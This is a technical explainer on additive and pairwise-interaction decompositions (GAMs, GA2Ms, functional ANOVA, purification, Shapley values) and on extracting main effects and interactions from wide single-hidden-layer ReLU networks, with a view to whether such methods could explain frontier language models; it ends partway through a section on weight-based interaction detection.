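# Additive and pairwise-interaction decompositions of neural networks, and whether they can explain frontier AI models

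## What are additive and pairwise-interaction models, and why do people call them interpretable?

An additive model is a statistical model whose prediction is a sum of pieces, each of which depends on one input. A pairwise-interaction model also has pieces that depend on two inputs at once. Statisticians use both kinds mostly on tables of data (medical records, credit histories, house sales), and many prefer them to more flexible models because a person can plot every piece and look at it. Some have since argued that a wide neural network with a single hidden layer is interpretable too, because its output splits into the same two kinds of pieces. It is much harder to tell whether any such split could explain the large language models now in use.

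### Curves and heat maps

A model in this setting is a function: some numbers x₁, x₂, …, xₚ go in and a prediction of some quantity y comes out. Linear regression predicts β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ, so each input gets one slope and nothing more. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, kept the sum but replaced each straight line with a smooth curve estimated from the data. The result is the generalised additive model, or GAM:

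g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here E[y] is the average value of y for the given inputs. Each shape function f gives the main effect of its input, which is the part of the output that depends on that input alone. The link function g puts the prediction on a scale where these effects can be added. A sum of shape functions can be any number, but a probability must be between 0 and 1, so the usual link for yes-or-no outcomes is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

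Hastie and Tibshirani used a sum of curves, one per input, mainly because estimating one general surface over many inputs breaks down in high dimensions, where the nearest data points are far away and an average over them is no longer local. Fitting one curve at a time avoids this problem. A further advantage was that each variable's contribution became easier to interpret. Their running example had three inputs (age, year of operation, and number of cancerous lymph nodes) for 306 breast cancer patients, and three plots showed the whole model.

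In an invented example, a hospital uses age and diastolic blood pressure (the lower of the two readings) to score a patient's risk of death on the log-odds scale. The constant is −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of about 10%. The age curve adds −0.3 for a 30-year-old and +0.3 for an 80-year-old. The pressure curve adds 0 for a normal reading of 70 and +0.8 for a dangerously low 40. An 80-year-old with a reading of 40 scores −2.2 + 0.3 + 0.8 = −1.1, a risk of 25%. A 30-year-old with the same reading scores −1.7, or 15%. The model is called additive because low pressure adds the same 0.8 at every age. This is true only on the log-odds scale. In probability, the same 0.8 raises the older patient's risk from 13% to 25% and the younger patient's from 8% to 15%.

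Now suppose that low pressure is really worse for the old than for the young. No choice of two curves can express this. The model needs a term that depends on both inputs jointly, f₁₂(age, pressure), for instance:

| | Pressure 40 | Pressure 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Age 30 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Age 80 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

With this term included, a fall in pressure from 70 to 40 adds 1.2 to the older patient's score but only 0.4 to the younger patient's. The table becomes a heat map if we use a finer grid and replace the numbers with colours. A reader of the full model then looks at two curves and one heat map.

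A pairwise interaction, in the strict sense, is the part of two variables' joint effect that a sum of main effects cannot capture, and the way a formula is written may not show which variables interact. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) gives the example log(x₁²x₃) + x₂x₃. The first term equals 2 log x₁ + log x₃, which is a sum of two main effects, so the only interaction is between x₂ and x₃, even though the formula also multiplies x₁² by x₃.

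That paper introduced the pairwise model under the name GA2M, a GAM with selected pairwise interactions added:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Plain GAMs were clearly less accurate than methods such as random forests, which average many decision trees and which nobody can read. Lou and three co-authors tried to close this gap by adding pairwise interactions. This cut the GAMs' error by 16% on average across five regression datasets, while the forests' error was 17% lower than that of plain GAMs. Choosing the pairs is difficult because p inputs have p(p − 1)/2 of them. Lou and colleagues devised a fast way to rank pairs and limited their work to problems with up to thousands of inputs. They considered testing the trillions of pairs among millions of inputs almost intractable.

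The order of an interaction is the number of inputs it involves. Third-order terms are mathematically possible, but they are hard to read because each one needs a whole stack of heat maps. Ibrahim, Afriat and colleagues, in *GRAND-SLAMIN’ Interpretable Additive Modeling with Structural Constraints* (2023), worked out how to extend their method to third-order terms but left them out of the experiments as too hard to interpret. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, found that third-order terms took too much computation and saw no significant gain from them in early trials. Their pairs-only model still ranked in the top third of more than 30 methods across 300 tabular datasets, so restricting a model to readable terms does not sacrifice much accuracy, at least on tabular data.

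### What "interpretable" meant

A hospital problem best illustrates what the makers of these models wanted. In the mid-1990s, a project in the United States trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that low-risk patients could be treated at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate system that produced readable rules learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their risk. But using the rule to decide whom to send home would have been dangerous. The networks had surely learned the same pattern. The team knew how to fix the asthma problem but worried more about similar patterns the networks might contain, so they chose logistic regression.

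Two decades later, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues fitted a GA2M to one of the project's datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. The model had 56 terms, one for each input and one for each of 10 pairs, out of 1,035 possible pairs. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression or random forests, and it showed the asthma pattern in a separate graph. An expert could delete that graph or redraw it so that asthma raised the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues had shifted every term to average zero over the training patients, so removing one did not bias the rest of the model.

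So "interpretable" meant that a person could see each term, check it against what doctors know, and edit it. Checking the terms also exposed a problem in the data. The curve for heart rate was oddly flat between 40 and 120 because the dataset had no heart rates in that range; someone had coded every normal reading as 0. The heat map for age and cancer made medical sense. Among patients with cancer, the youngest had the highest risk, while among the rest, risk rose with age, probably because childhood and adult cancers differ.

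These results are good, but they have limits, several of which the makers stated themselves. The curves describe correlations, and they can change when someone adds or removes an input and retrains the model. Hastie and Tibshirani had already warned that when inputs depend on one another, different sets of curves can add up to the same fitted surface. The usual remedy, functional ANOVA, imposes extra conditions that single out one set. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues note in a footnote to *Neural Additive Models* (2021) that a GAM is interpretable only if its features are, a condition that matters a great deal for language models.

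Size also limits interpretability. Caruana's team also built a model of hospital readmission with 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms. They plotted only the six terms that contributed most to risk for each of three patients, and did not try to examine the whole model. They argued, reasonably, that fewer than 100 terms usually matter for any one patient. But with a few thousand inputs, they had switched from interpreting the whole model to interpreting individual predictions.

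A more formal objection is that some questions about a GAM are hard to answer even though every term can be plotted. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) examines how much computation it takes to answer common questions, such as which smallest set of inputs is enough to guarantee a given decision. If the shape functions are splines (smooth curves pieced together from polynomials), a computer can find that set efficiently. If they are neural networks or boosted trees and the inputs are continuous, the problem is coNP-hard, which means that no efficient general method exists under standard assumptions. This objection doesn't affect the pneumonia case, because the doctors there needed only to look at the graphs.

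### From tables to networks

The neural network closest to these models has a single hidden layer:

f(x) = β₀ + Σₖ βₖ σ(bₖ + wₖ·x), with k running from 1 to m

Each of the m neurons takes a weighted sum of all the inputs, adds a constant bₖ, and applies a nonlinear function σ. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), σ(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output is a weighted sum of the neurons' values, and m is the network's width. Sudjianto, Qiu and colleagues (2021) trained wide networks of this type in *Linear Iterative Feature Embedding* and called them intrinsically interpretable. Their main example uses 116 neurons to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 9 inputs.

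That formula adds up neurons rather than functions of single inputs, so it isn't yet a GAM. For example, the neuron max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), whose inputs can each be 0 or 1, outputs 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so x₁ affects the output only when x₂ is 1. Any neuron with nonzero weights on many inputs can mix all of them in this way, so turning 116 neurons into a list of main effects and pairwise interactions takes further work.

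Language models use a deeper network called a transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each into a long vector of numbers. Every layer adds its output to the vector at each token position, and this running sum is called the residual stream. Attention layers move information between positions. At each position, an attention layer uses the current vectors to compute how much weight to give the other positions (in most language models, only the earlier ones), then adds a weighted mix of information from their vectors. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. In its basic form, it is exactly the single-hidden-layer network above, except that it outputs a vector instead of one number. A transformer stacks many pairs of attention and MLP layers, then uses the final vector at a position to compute a score for every possible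 next token. A language model therefore contains many copies of the shallow network that statisticians call interpretable, but the inputs to each copy are coordinates of an internal vector, which don't come with names like "age".

### Kinds of decomposition

People use the word "decomposition" for both global and local descriptions of a model. A global decomposition is one set of terms that holds for every input, as the pneumonia graphs do. A local one holds only around a single input or prompt. LIME, a widely used local method, takes one prediction of a complicated model and fits a simple model, often a linear one, to the complicated model's behaviour near that input. Another input may need quite different coefficients.

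It also matters whether the terms are built into the model or found after training. A GAM is additive by construction. Agarwal and colleagues built their neural additive models (NAMs) by training a separate neural network for each input and adding up the outputs. They could therefore call the resulting graphs "an exact description of how NAMs compute a prediction". People train an ordinary network without this restriction and afterwards look for main effects and pairs that imitate it. These usually don't reproduce the network exactly, and truncation, which keeps the terms up to order two and drops the rest, may discard a little or a lot.

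Reconstruction R² measures how much survives. If f is the model and h the decomposition that stands in for it, then

R² = 1 − E[(f(x) − h(x))²] / Var[f(x)]

where the average and the variance run over a stated distribution of inputs. A value of 1 means that the decomposition reproduces the model's output exactly, and 0 means that it does no better than always giving the model's average output. The words "stated distribution" matter. Go back to the neuron that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If each input is independently 1 half of the time, the two main effects alone reach an R² of 0.67, and the pairwise term supplies the rest. If each is 1 in 80% of cases, the main effects reach 0.89. The neuron has not changed at all.

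Many papers on interpretable models report a different R², which compares predictions with data. Sudjianto and colleagues reported a value of 0.946 on the bicycle data. That value is for a fuller network than their 116-neuron example, which they had cut down with a small loss of accuracy. It shows that the fuller network predicts rentals well, but it does not measure how well a set of curves and heat maps would reproduce the network.

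People came to call these models interpretable when working with 3, 9 or 46 inputs, each with a name and a fixed meaning, and the claim was already harder to defend at 4,000. A frontier model, one of the most capable language models of its time, can take many thousands of tokens at once and pass them through dozens of layers. The token at position 312 may be "not" in one prompt and a comma in the next, so there is no obvious curve to draw for that position. Main effects and pairwise interactions between tokens may still account for most of what such a model does. It might instead be necessary to examine the model's internals layer by layer, or to build the model differently from the start. If none of these approaches works, the original reasons for calling additive and pairwise models interpretable do not apply to frontier models.

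## When does a model have one correct decomposition?

A model's curves and heat maps can change while every prediction stays the same. In the invented hospital example, the age curve added −0.3 at age 30 and +0.3 at age 80. Suppose we subtract 0.6 from the curve at age 80 and add 0.6 to both cells for age 80 in the heat map of age and blood pressure. Every patient keeps the same score, but the age curve is now flat, and a doctor looking at it would conclude that age on its own makes no difference. More generally, we can add any function of x₁ to f₁(x₁) and subtract it from f₁₂(x₁, x₂) without changing the predictions, so a GA2M has infinitely many sets of graphs unless we impose an extra condition that only one set satisfies.

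Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) showed in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* that one function can be written with very different main effects and interactions, which can be badly misleading. For example, the neuron max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes f = x₁·x₂ when its inputs are 0 or 1. Written as a product, f has an interaction and no main effects. But f also equals x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ OR x₂), where the bracket is 1 if at least one input is 1. This form has two strong main effects and a negative interaction. With continuous inputs, x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ likewise equals (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1, which seems to have no main effects.

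The same problem occurs with real data. Lengerich's team trained boosted trees on Californian house prices and plotted the joint term for latitude and longitude. The plot showed the highest prices in the Pacific Ocean. This peak disappeared once they moved everything that latitude or longitude could explain alone into the main effects.

### Independent inputs

Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) removes this freedom. Wassily Hoeffding introduced it in 1948 for inputs that are statistically independent. It writes the model as a constant plus terms of every order,

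f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + f₁₂…ₚ(x₁, …, xₚ)

and requires each term except the constant to average to zero over each of its own inputs, whatever the values of the others. For a heat map, this means that every row and every column must average to zero.

Only one set of terms meets these conditions, and averaging finds it. Average both sides over all the inputs, and only the constant survives. Average over everything except x₁, and only f₀ and f₁ survive. Continuing in this way gives

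f₀ = E[f]

f₁(x₁) = E[f | x₁] − f₀

f₁₂(x₁, x₂) = E[f | x₁, x₂] − f₁(x₁) − f₂(x₂) − f₀

where E[f | x₁] is the model's average output among inputs with that value of x₁. For a set S of inputs, the general formula is

f_S = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) E[f | x_T], summed over all subsets T of S

where |S| is the number of inputs in S.

The terms are also orthogonal, which means that the product of any two different terms averages to zero. The reason is simple. At least one of the two terms has an input that the other lacks, and averaging over that input first gives zero. No covariances are left over, so the variance of the output is the sum of the variances of the terms:

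Var[f] = Σ Var[f_S]

Each term's share of the variance, Var[f_S] / Var[f], is its Sobol' index, and the shares add up to 1. If we truncate the decomposition to main effects and pairwise interactions, the reconstruction R² is the sum of their shares. No other sum of functions of one or two inputs has a higher R² on the same input distribution.

### The same function under three distributions

Now work through f = x₁·x₂ when the two inputs are independent and each equals 1 with probability p. The average output is p². If x₁ = 1, the output is 1 with probability p, and if x₁ = 0, it is always 0, so E[f | x₁] = p·x₁. The terms are therefore

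f₀ = p²,  f₁ = p(x₁ − p),  f₂ = p(x₂ − p),  f₁₂ = (x₁ − p)(x₂ − p)

Each main effect has variance p³(1 − p), and the interaction has variance p²(1 − p)². The total variance is p²(1 − p²), so each main effect accounts for p/(1 + p) of it and the interaction accounts for (1 − p)/(1 + p).

| p | Constant | Each main effect at (1, 1) | Interaction at (1, 1) | Variance share of each main effect | Variance share of the interaction |
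|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 9% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 47% | 5% |

In every row, the constant, the two main effects and the interaction at (1, 1) add up to 1, the function's value there. When p = 0.9, the other input is usually 1, so changing one input usually changes the output, and the two main effects describe the function well. When p = 0.1, the other input is usually 0, so changing one input usually does nothing, and the interaction dominates.

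Whether a model "is mostly main effects" depends on the distribution of inputs as well as the model, and the share can range from 18% to 95% even for a function as simple as this one. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) explains that the expansion is unique once analysts assign one distribution to the inputs, but that in environmental and climate science they often cannot settle on one.

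Lengerich and colleagues encountered this problem with COMPAS, a score that courts in the United States use to guide bail decisions. They fitted additive models with pairwise terms to imitate the score, then computed the terms under several distributions, including a uniform one and that of the data. The strength of the main effects varied considerably with this choice, which matters to an auditor who wants to know how much a defendant's race contributes to the score. They recommend using the true distribution of the data, but concede that people seldom know it. One can also argue for using the training sample itself, since the model was trained on nothing else. But people may later use the model on quite different inputs, and each term's share can then be quite different too.

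A decomposition can instead use a reference input and measure every effect as a change from it, which requires no distribution. With (0, 0) as the reference, x₁·x₂ has no main effects and an interaction of 1 at (1, 1). With (1, 1) as the reference, it has two main effects of −1 and an interaction of +1 at (0, 0). Each decomposition is unique for its reference, but it depends on that reference instead of on a distribution, and its terms no longer split the variance.

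### Dependent inputs

In most real data the inputs are related, and then the averaging formula fails. Suppose the function is x₁·x₂ again, and each input equals 1 half of the time, but the two inputs agree in 80% of cases. The average output is 0.4. Among cases with x₁ = 1 it is 0.8, so the formula gives x₁ = 1 a main effect of +0.4, and x₂ = 1 gets the same. At (1, 1), the constant and the main effects add up to 1.2, so the interaction has to be −0.2 to bring the total down to the actual output of 1. A negative interaction makes no sense for a function that is 1 only when both inputs are 1. It arises because x₁ = 1 makes x₂ = 1 likely, so each main effect includes part of the other's and the formula counts that part twice.

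A weaker condition called hierarchical orthogonality, which Charles Stone used in *The Use of Polynomial Splines and Their Tensor Products* (1994), solves this. It requires each term to be orthogonal to every function of a smaller subset of its own inputs. For example, f₁₂ must be orthogonal to all functions of x₁ alone and all functions of x₂ alone, but f₁ and f₂ may be correlated. In 2007 Giles Hooker restated the decomposition as a least-squares problem with these conditions as constraints.

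In the 80% example, the condition gives a constant of 0.4 and main effects of +0.25 when an input is 1 and −0.25 when it is 0. The interaction is −0.4 when the inputs differ and +0.1 when they agree, so it is positive again at (1, 1). In the row x₁ = 1, the interaction values weighted by their cell probabilities sum to 0.4 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0, as the condition requires.

The variances of the terms no longer add up to the total variance. Each main effect accounts for 26% of the total and the interaction for 17%, while the remaining 31% comes from the covariance between the main effects. Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, define each term's share as its variance plus its covariances with the other terms. This gives shares of 42%, 42% and 17%, which add up to 100% apart from rounding. However, covariances can be negative,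 so a share can be negative too, and then it is not a fraction of the variance in the ordinary sense.

With three or more dependent inputs, truncation does not always leave the best available sum of main effects. The term f₁₂ is orthogonal to functions of x₁ and of x₂ but may be correlated with x₃, so refitting the curve for x₃ after deleting f₁₂ could recover some of what was lost.

The terms can be unique even when the inputs are dependent, if the dependence is limited. Stone, Hansen and colleagues (1997), in *Polynomial Splines and their Tensor Products in Extended Linear Modeling*, assume that the joint density is bounded away from zero and infinity, which makes the terms unique except on a set of inputs with probability zero. Chastaing and colleagues relaxed this assumption, requiring the joint density to be at least some fixed fraction of what it would be if any two groups of inputs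 were independent. Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, require only that no group of inputs exactly determines another and that the statistical dependence between groups is not too strong. They also proved that the averaging formula agrees with the hierarchical decomposition only when the inputs are independent.

Il Idrissi and colleagues also point out that hierarchical orthogonality is itself a choice, and that a different rule for separating the terms could lead to a different decomposition that is just as unique. The practical argument for hierarchical orthogonality is that it leaves in an interaction only what smaller sets of inputs cannot explain, so a reader learns as much as possible from the simple graphs.

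### Purification

Lengerich and colleagues developed a method called purification that computes these terms for any model that is constant within cells, as tree-based models are. It moves effects between terms without changing the model's predictions. For a pair of variables, it takes the weighted average of each row of the heat map, subtracts it from that row, and adds it to the main effect of the row's variable. It does the same with the columns, and repeats until every row and column averages to zero. Finally, it moves the average of each main effect into the constant. If the model has higher-order terms, the procedure starts at the highest order and works down.

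For x₁·x₂ with four equally likely cells, subtracting the row averages and then the column averages once is enough. The heat map starts with 1 in one cell and 0 in the others, and ends with +0.25 where the inputs agree and −0.25 where they differ. In the 80% example, subtracting the column averages makes the row averages nonzero again, so the process has to repeat. The value at (1, 1) goes from 1 to 0.2, 0.04, 0.136 and then 0.078, approaching 0.1. Lengerich's team proved that the amount left to move at least halves with each iteration, and in their tests almost all of it moved in the first iteration.

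The purified heat map for OR has the same pattern as the one for AND with the signs reversed, so the two functions have interactions of equal strength. Purification also changed the interpretation of an earlier study, which had tested random forests on artificial genetic data generated from several formulas and was pessimistic about their ability to learn interactions. Two of the formulas, labelled "interaction only" and "synergistic", have equally strong interactions, but the main effects are three times as strong in the second. The results therefore support a milder criticism, that the forests were better at finding interactions between variables with strong main effects.

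### The 2026 formulas

Purification works only on models made of cells, and it requires the probability of every cell. For other models with dependent inputs, researchers had theorems showing that a decomposition exists but no explicit expressions for its terms. In June 2026, *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* still described computing the decomposition as an open problem. Two papers from one group have now solved much of it.

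Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, treat inputs that take a finite number of values. Their building blocks are signs divided by probabilities. For two binary inputs, the block for the pair is

φ₁₂(x₁, x₂) = s(x₁, x₂) / P(x₁, x₂)

where s is +1 if the inputs agree and −1 if they differ. An average multiplies each cell by its probability, which cancels the denominator and leaves only the signs, and these add up to zero along every row and column. In the 80% example the pair's block is 1/0.4 = 2.5 in the two cells where the inputs agree and −1/0.1 = −10 in the other two. Multiplying it by 0.04 gives the interaction found above. Inputs with more categories need several blocks of this kind for each set of inputs, and a system of linear equations determines the multipliers. If every combination of categories has positive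 probability, the solution is unique.

The system has one equation for each combination of input values, so solving it exactly is practical only up to about 10,000 combinations. Just 14 yes-or-no inputs exceed that limit, with 16,384 combinations.

The second paper, *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026), extends the idea to continuous inputs scaled to lie between −1 and 1. It replaces the signs with products of Legendre polynomials, a standard family of curves. Each polynomial it uses averages to zero over the interval, and dividing each product by the density of the inputs involved produces the same cancellation. The main theorem is that these functions form a Riesz basis, which means that every model with finite variance is a combination of them in exactly one way, and that a small change in the model's output can cause only a limited change in the multipliers.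 The theorem gives the exact terms if the density is known, but Ferrere and colleagues estimate it from data and leave open how errors in that estimate affect the terms. They tested truncated versions, keeping main effects and at most pairwise interactions, on trained models.

### What fails when combinations are rare or missing

The continuous theorem assumes that the joint density stays between two positive constants everywhere in the box. The lower bound is harder to satisfy, because it requires every combination of input values, however unusual, to occur with at least some minimum frequency.

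Without that limit, the decomposition first loses its stability. Suppose two binary inputs, each equal to 1 half of the time, agree in 99% of cases. The function x₁ − x₂ is then zero on 99% of inputs and has a variance of 0.01. Its two main effects, x₁ − 0.5 and 0.5 − x₂, almost entirely cancel out, but each has a variance of 0.25, which is 25 times the total. Two networks whose outputs differ by x₁ − x₂ would be nearly indistinguishable in use, but their curves for each input would differ by 0.5 at every point. In their continuous estimator, Ferrere and colleagues replace any estimated density below a small threshold, typically 0.01, with that threshold. This keeps the numbers from becoming extremely large, but the cancellation is no longer exact in sparse regions.

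If the two inputs are always equal, the decomposition also stops being unique. x₁ − x₂ is then zero on every input that occurs, so adding any multiple of it to a model shifts credit between the two inputs without changing any prediction. Ferrere and colleagues call the choice between them arbitrary, and more data from the same source could not settle it.

A single missing combination causes a different problem. In another of their examples, (1, 1) never occurs. A constant and two main effects can then reproduce any function on the three remaining cells, so no interaction term is needed. The usual building block for the pair also averages −1 instead of zero. The function x₁·x₂ is zero on all three cells, so every term in its decomposition is zero. The decomposition therefore doesn't show what the model would do if both inputs were 1.

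Some categorical datasets contain every combination of their variables' values, such as a standard dataset on car evaluation with 6 variables and 1,728 combinations. With more variables, gaps are common. A standard dataset on mushrooms has 22 variables and about 10¹⁴ possible combinations, of which the sample contains at most 8,124. Ferrere and colleagues handle such cases by going through the building blocks from the simplest upwards and skipping any that the earlier ones can reproduce. This yields one sensible decomposition, but it depends partly on the order in which they try the blocks. They say that the ambiguity comes from the data and would arise with any GAM-like method. Text is a far more extreme case, since almost none of the possible token sequences ever occur.

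### Shapley values

Many people encounter these terms only in the form of Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory and give each input a single number for each prediction. SHAP, a widely used explanation tool, computes values of this kind. To get them from a functional ANOVA, divide each term equally among the inputs it involves:

shapᵢ(x) = Σ f_S(x_S) / |S|, summed over all sets S that contain i

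For x₁·x₂ at (1, 1) with independent inputs and p = 0.5, each input gets its main effect of 0.25 plus half of the interaction, for a Shapley value of 0.375. The two values sum to 0.75, the difference between the output and its average. A model with two main effects of 0.375 and no interaction would have the same Shapley values at this point, so we cannot tell from the Shapley values alone whether the inputs interact. This calculation matches conditional-expectation SHAP when the inputs are independent, but the two can differ when the inputs are dependent. In the 80% example at (1, 0), x₁ gets 0.05 from the hierarchical terms and 0.20 from conditional-expectation SHAP.

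## How are main effects and interactions read from a wide single-hidden-layer network?

Functional ANOVA defines the main effects and interactions we want from a trained network, but computing them by averaging over all the other inputs soon takes a lot of computation. A single-hidden-layer network is simple enough that several groups have tried to get these terms more directly, from its weights or slopes. Sudjianto and colleagues, who trained the 116-neuron bicycle network, make the strongest claim for this kind of model.

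Each neuron responds to one weighted sum of the inputs, called an index. We can therefore plot everything a neuron does on a single graph, which is flat up to a threshold and then a straight line. Statisticians call a sum of curves, each with its own index, an additive index model:

f(x) = β₀ + Σ gₖ(wₖ·x)

A GAM is the special case in which every index contains just one input. In a ReLU network each gₖ is a hinge, and neurons whose indices point in the same direction add up to a line with several bends. As long as the same neurons stay active, the network is exactly a linear regression. The network is transparent in the sense that these descriptions are exact, whereas LIME approximates a network with a simpler model.

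Unlike a single input, an index such as a weighted sum of hour, temperature and wind speed has no unit or name, and a plot of it is of little use to someone who wants to know how temperature affects the output.

### Building the network

Wide single-hidden-layer networks are hard to train directly. The method of Sudjianto's team, Linear Iterative Feature Embedding (LIFE), assembles one from many narrow networks. Their illustration goes as follows:

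1. Train a network with three neurons on all the data. For each neuron, collect the records whose weighted sum exceeds a cutoff. Discard any subset that is very small or nearly as large as the full dataset. Two subsets remain.
2. Train a new three-neuron network on each of the two subsets, which gives six neurons. Apply these neurons to the full training data to define six new subsets, and discard the unsuitable ones again. Four remain.
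3. Train a two-neuron network on each of the four subsets, which gives eight neurons.
4. Run all the training data through the eight neurons and fit a linear or logistic regression to their outputs, with a penalty that can remove redundant neurons.

The regression coefficients become the output weights βₖ, giving an ordinary single-hidden-layer network with up to eight neurons. Training on different subsets helps because the small networks then make different errors. The squared error of a weighted average of models equals the average squared error of its members minus the average squared difference between their predictions and the combined prediction. Smaller subsets increase this difference but make each member less accurate, so the method discards subsets that are too small or too large.

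The networks predict well. LIFE with its better optimiser was more accurate than XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree method, on four of seven real regression datasets and slightly less accurate on the other three. It was more accurate than random forests on six. On the bicycle data, it was about as accurate as XGBoost and much more accurate than random forests. The differences in classification were mostly small. LIFE was also much faster than training a wide network directly, taking 216 seconds instead of 2,881 on the largest regression dataset.

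### From neurons to slopes

The bicycle data consist of about 17,000 hourly rental counts from 2011 and 2012, with information on weather and time. Sudjianto's team measured the importance of each of the 116 neurons by how much its contribution varies relative to the output:

importanceₖ = sd(βₖ σ(bₖ + wₖ·x)) / sd(f(x))

Here sd is the standard deviation over the data. Only 13 neurons exceeded 2% of the largest value. Multiplying each neuron's value by its weights distributes the importance over the inputs. In the resulting heat map, hour and working day were the strongest inputs in almost every important neuron, followed by temperature.

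This measure is easy to compute, but it treats neurons separately, and neurons can cancel each other. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, give a simple example. If z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, then

max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z

Both neurons contain an interaction between x₁ and x₂, but the interactions cancel when one neuron is subtracted from the other, leaving only a sum of main effects. Tsang et al. think such exact cancellation is very unlikely in a trained network because the weights fluctuate randomly. They are probably right, but partial cancellation is enough to make a list of important neurons misleading.

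Local linear equations avoid this problem because they add up the neurons first. Each input switches some neurons on and leaves the others off, and the inputs with the same on-off pattern form an activation region, which has flat boundaries. Within a region, the slope of the output with respect to xⱼ is the sum of βₖwₖⱼ over the active neurons. For example, the neuron max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), with x₁ and x₂ each between 0 and 1, has two regions. Both slopes are 0 where x₁ + x₂ is below 1, and both are 1 where it is above. The slope for x₁ therefore depends on x₂, which means the two variables interact.

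In principle, the flat boundaries of 116 neurons can cut a nine-dimensional space into about 8 trillion regions, but Sudjianto's team found only 47 that contained at least three data points. They standardised the inputs to make the slopes comparable, then plotted the nine slopes in each region as a line across nine parallel axes. An input whose slopes are large and always have the same sign has a consistent effect, and one whose slopes are all near zero has little effect. Hour, working day and temperature had large slopes of both signs. Such slopes can mean that an input has a curved main effect or that it interacts with another input, and the plot alone doesn't show which.

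Deep ReLU networks have exact local equations too. In *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020) derived the local equation for any number of layers. Their toy example, with two inputs and six neurons in two layers, has 22 regions. They also identified a serious problem in networks with too many parameters, which is that a region may contain a single training example. The equation there describes the network correctly, but one example is no evidence that its slopes reflect anything in the data. They proposed merging such regions with their neighbours. Exact local equations can't be what makes a shallow network interpretable, because then every ReLU network would be interpretable, however deep.

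### Separating main effects from interactions

LIFE's main tool for interactions treats the slopes themselves as data. Every record has a slope αₘ for each input xₘ, taken from its region's equation. The method then works in two stages:

1. Smooth αₘ against its own input, which gives the average slope at each value, gₘ(xₘ) = E[αₘ | xₘ].
2. Subtract this curve and smooth what is left against every other input in turn, which gives gₘₖ(xₖ) = E[αₘ − gₘ(xₘ) | xₖ].

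If gₘₖ is not flat, the effect of xₘ changes with xₖ, so the two inputs interact. The standard deviation of the curve measures the strength of the interaction. For example, f = x₁² + x₁x₂, with independent inputs that average zero, has slope 2x₁ + x₂ in x₁. Smoothing this slope against x₁ gives 2x₁, from the square. Subtracting 2x₁ and smoothing the remainder against x₂ gives x₂, from the product. If the inputs were correlated, skipping the subtraction would make the bend in x₁'s own curve also appear in the plot against x₂ and look like an interaction.

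The curve from the first stage shows slopes. Adding them up from left to right gives the effect, called an accumulated local effects (ALE) curve. This curve matches the main effect in functional ANOVA, apart from a constant, if the inputs are independent. When inputs are dependent, it generally differs from the hierarchical main effect, so the choice of definition still matters.

For the bicycle network, the strongest interactions were between hour and working day, hour and weekday, and hour and temperature. The first two are easy to believe, since commuters ride at rush hour on working days. The ALE curves were also sensible, with more rentals at moderate temperature and humidity. However, plausibility is the only evidence here that these results are correct. The method only ranks pairs by strength, so an analyst would still have to compute the pairwise terms to get heat maps that add up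 to the network's output.

Sudjianto's team mention an interaction that smoothing can miss. If the slope for x₁ is x₁x₂ and the inputs are independent with mean zero, smoothing the slope against x₁ gives zero because x₂ averages out, and smoothing it against x₂ gives zero because x₁ does. They attribute this to using one stage rather than two, but the second stage misses the interaction as well, because subtracting a zero curve changes nothing. A function with this kind of slope, such as x₁²x₂, can still be detected through its slope for x₂, which is x₁² and so varies with x₁.

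Other interactions appear in neither of a pair's two plots, so flat plots do not show that interactions are absent. The interaction in x₁²x₂² disappears from all the plots if the inputs are also symmetric around zero. A worse case is x₁x₂x₃. Its slope for x₁ is x₂x₃, which averages to zero whichever single input we hold fixed. The same is true of the other two slopes, so all nine plots are flat. Sudjianto's team say that their method can identify most common interaction patterns, which seems fair for tabular data, where pure three-way products are probably rare.

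### Interactions from the weights

Tsang and colleagues ignore the slopes and look for interactions directly in the weights. Their starting point is that two inputs can interact only if both feed into some common neuron, because the network simply adds up everything that stays separate. For a single-hidden-layer network, they measure the strength of an interaction among a set S of inputs as

ω(S) = Σₖ |βₖ| · min |wₖⱼ|, with the minimum taken over the inputs j in S

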